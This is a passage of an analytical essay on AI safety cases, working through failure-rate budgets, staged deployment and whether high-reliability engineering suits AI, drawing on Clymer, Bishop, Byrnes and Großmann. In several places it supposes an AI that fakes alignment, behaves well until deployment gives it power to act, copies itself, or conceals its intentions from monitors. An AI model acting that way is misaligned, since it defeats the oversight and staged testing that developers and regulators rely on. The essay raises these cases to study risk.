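The first three arguments each address a different part of the running example's calculation. An inability argument reduces the number of systems that count. If it covers 85 of the 100 systems, the other 15 can each have a failure rate of about 1 in 1,500. A control argument reduces the chance that a failure leads to catastrophe, and a trustworthiness argument supports a low failure rate directly.

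Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working as systems become more capable. Developers will then need trustworthiness arguments, and showing that a system isn't merely pretending to be aligned will probably require fundamental advances in research. The paper rates 16 example arguments on practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none gets full marks on all three. It also recommends that regulators review a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. This seems wise, since the developer has an incentive to overlook weaknesses in its own argument.

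A safety case can also be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) shows that doubt about the safety case, like the doubt in an expert's prior belief, usually accounts for most of the risk from a new system. If an assessor is 99% confident that a failure rate is at most one in a billion, but thinks it could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if the argument is wrong, the worst-case average is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. Claiming one in a trillion instead would barely change that average.

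Suppose one safety case covers all 100 systems in the running example and claims a failure rate of one in a million. Assessors are 99% confident in it, but if it is wrong, the true rate is 10% and at least one of the 100 systems will almost certainly fail. The 1% doubt alone therefore uses up the whole limit.

### Extending use in stages

Developers can start with a small deployment and expand it as long as nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how fast a deployment can expand, using self-driving vehicles as the example. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that a vehicle's design has no dangerous faults, then after any period of safe operation the assessor can be about 95% confident that about five times as much further operation will be free of accidents.

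The limit in the running example requires 99% confidence. Applying their results to training runs instead of vehicle trips shows how many further systems a record of 20 clean ones would support:

| Initial confidence that the method never fails | Further systems supported |
|---|---|
| 53% | fewer than 1 |
| 86% | 4 |
| 94% | 12 |
| 96% | 20 |
| 98% | 100 |

A developer who starts at 94% could go from 20 clean systems to 32, then to 51, 82 and 131. But each of these four steps adds a risk of up to 1%, so the total could reach nearly 4%, which is over the limit even though the work was divided into stages.

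Training systems in stages reduces the total risk only if early failures are visible and survivable. Suppose a training method has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that makes one system in ten fail. If the first failure is a catastrophe, training 100 systems in stages leaves the risk at about 10%. If developers can instead train 20 systems in safe conditions and recognize any failure, they will discover the flaw, if it exists, 88% of the time, and the total risk falls to about 1.2%.

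The faster use grows, the less time ahead a safe record supports. With the factor of five, a fleet of constant size that has been safe for one year can run for another five years. If manufacturers add vehicles at a steady rate, one safe year supports only about 17 more months. If use of an AI system grew tenfold every year, its record would never support more than about nine more months.

Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have substantial initial confidence that a self-driving car for public roads has no dangerous faults, because such cars rely on machine learning. Even confidence based on careful engineering can be badly misplaced. They note that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

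Staging works in aviation partly because no single fault is allowed to bring down an aircraft, so most faults cause minor incidents first. Airlines report these incidents, and manufacturers fix the faults. AI developers have had warnings of this kind too, such as the break-ins of 2026. But the calculation assumes that the chance of failure per use stays the same as use expands. A system that is waiting for enough power to act would behave well in every small deployment, and expansion could give it that power.

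Byrnes makes the point with an analogy in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* If people fear that a nuclear weapon of a certain yield could ignite the atmosphere, testing weapons with a tenth and then a fifth of that yield doesn't help, because each test shows only that the atmosphere survived the yield tested.

### Whether the engineering approach fits AI at all

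Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had argued that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. Achiam wanted specifications, hundreds of pages long, of how AI should behave and what errors are acceptable. Byrnes is a physicist whose former colleagues built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which had to work the first time it entered the sun's corona. In such projects, engineers know exactly what the device has to do and in what conditions. They understand it well enough to predict its measurements, and they test those predictions in detail.

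Byrnes thinks this can't work for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, because nobody can specify in advance what such a company should do. Amazon's founder couldn't have followed a specification for a cloud computing business in 1994, before anyone had thought of that kind of business. Yet Byrnes thinks these practices are the only way to make something work the first time in a new situation. The specification would presumably have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, and Byrnes admits not knowing how to write or test such a specification.

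One commenter replied that AI companies already write long specifications for their models, and that these grow as the models improve. Another suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate at resisting certain attacks. Byrnes answered that reliability in familiar conditions is different from robustness in new ones. A car could be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and barely work in cold rain.

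A third commenter, an engineer who had built large computer networks, knew how to turn 99% reliability into 99.99%, the improvement the running example needs. But engineers achieve this largely through redundancy, which again depends on failures being independent. Byrnes's objection therefore applies most strongly to causes that make every system fail at once when conditions change, and less to individual failures, which ordinary engineering can do a lot to contain.

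Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that making failures rare isn't enough, because they accumulate over millions of uses, a failed system may copy itself, and competition may favor systems that drift away from what their developers intended. The calculation here already accounts for accumulation by dividing the limit by the number of systems. It leaves out the other two effects, both of which would lower the tolerable rate.

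Großmann also cites proofs that no general procedure can verify whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. As Großmann acknowledges, the proofs concern the worst case, so they don't rule out showing that a particular system is probably safe.

A more serious problem for the calculation is that individually sound systems can cause harm together. Großmann describes an experiment in which groups of AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. In another experiment, pressure to conform pushed a population of agents toward the opposite of their default opinions. These studies did not establish that the individual agents were fully aligned, so the evidence is only suggestive.

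The effect could still be large, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. 100 systems form 4,950 pairs. If each pair had a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe together, the pairs alone would use up about half of the 1% limit. Any safety case covering many systems therefore needs Clymer and colleagues' last step, which covers interactions.

Großmann concludes that safety has to be a continuing process, in which developers and institutions monitor the effects of AI and adapt as problems appear. That is good advice for harms a society can recover from. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that recovery can't be the main strategy when a failure would be irreversible. In that case, monitoring can at most provide early warning from near misses, and a system that conceals its intentions may not give any.
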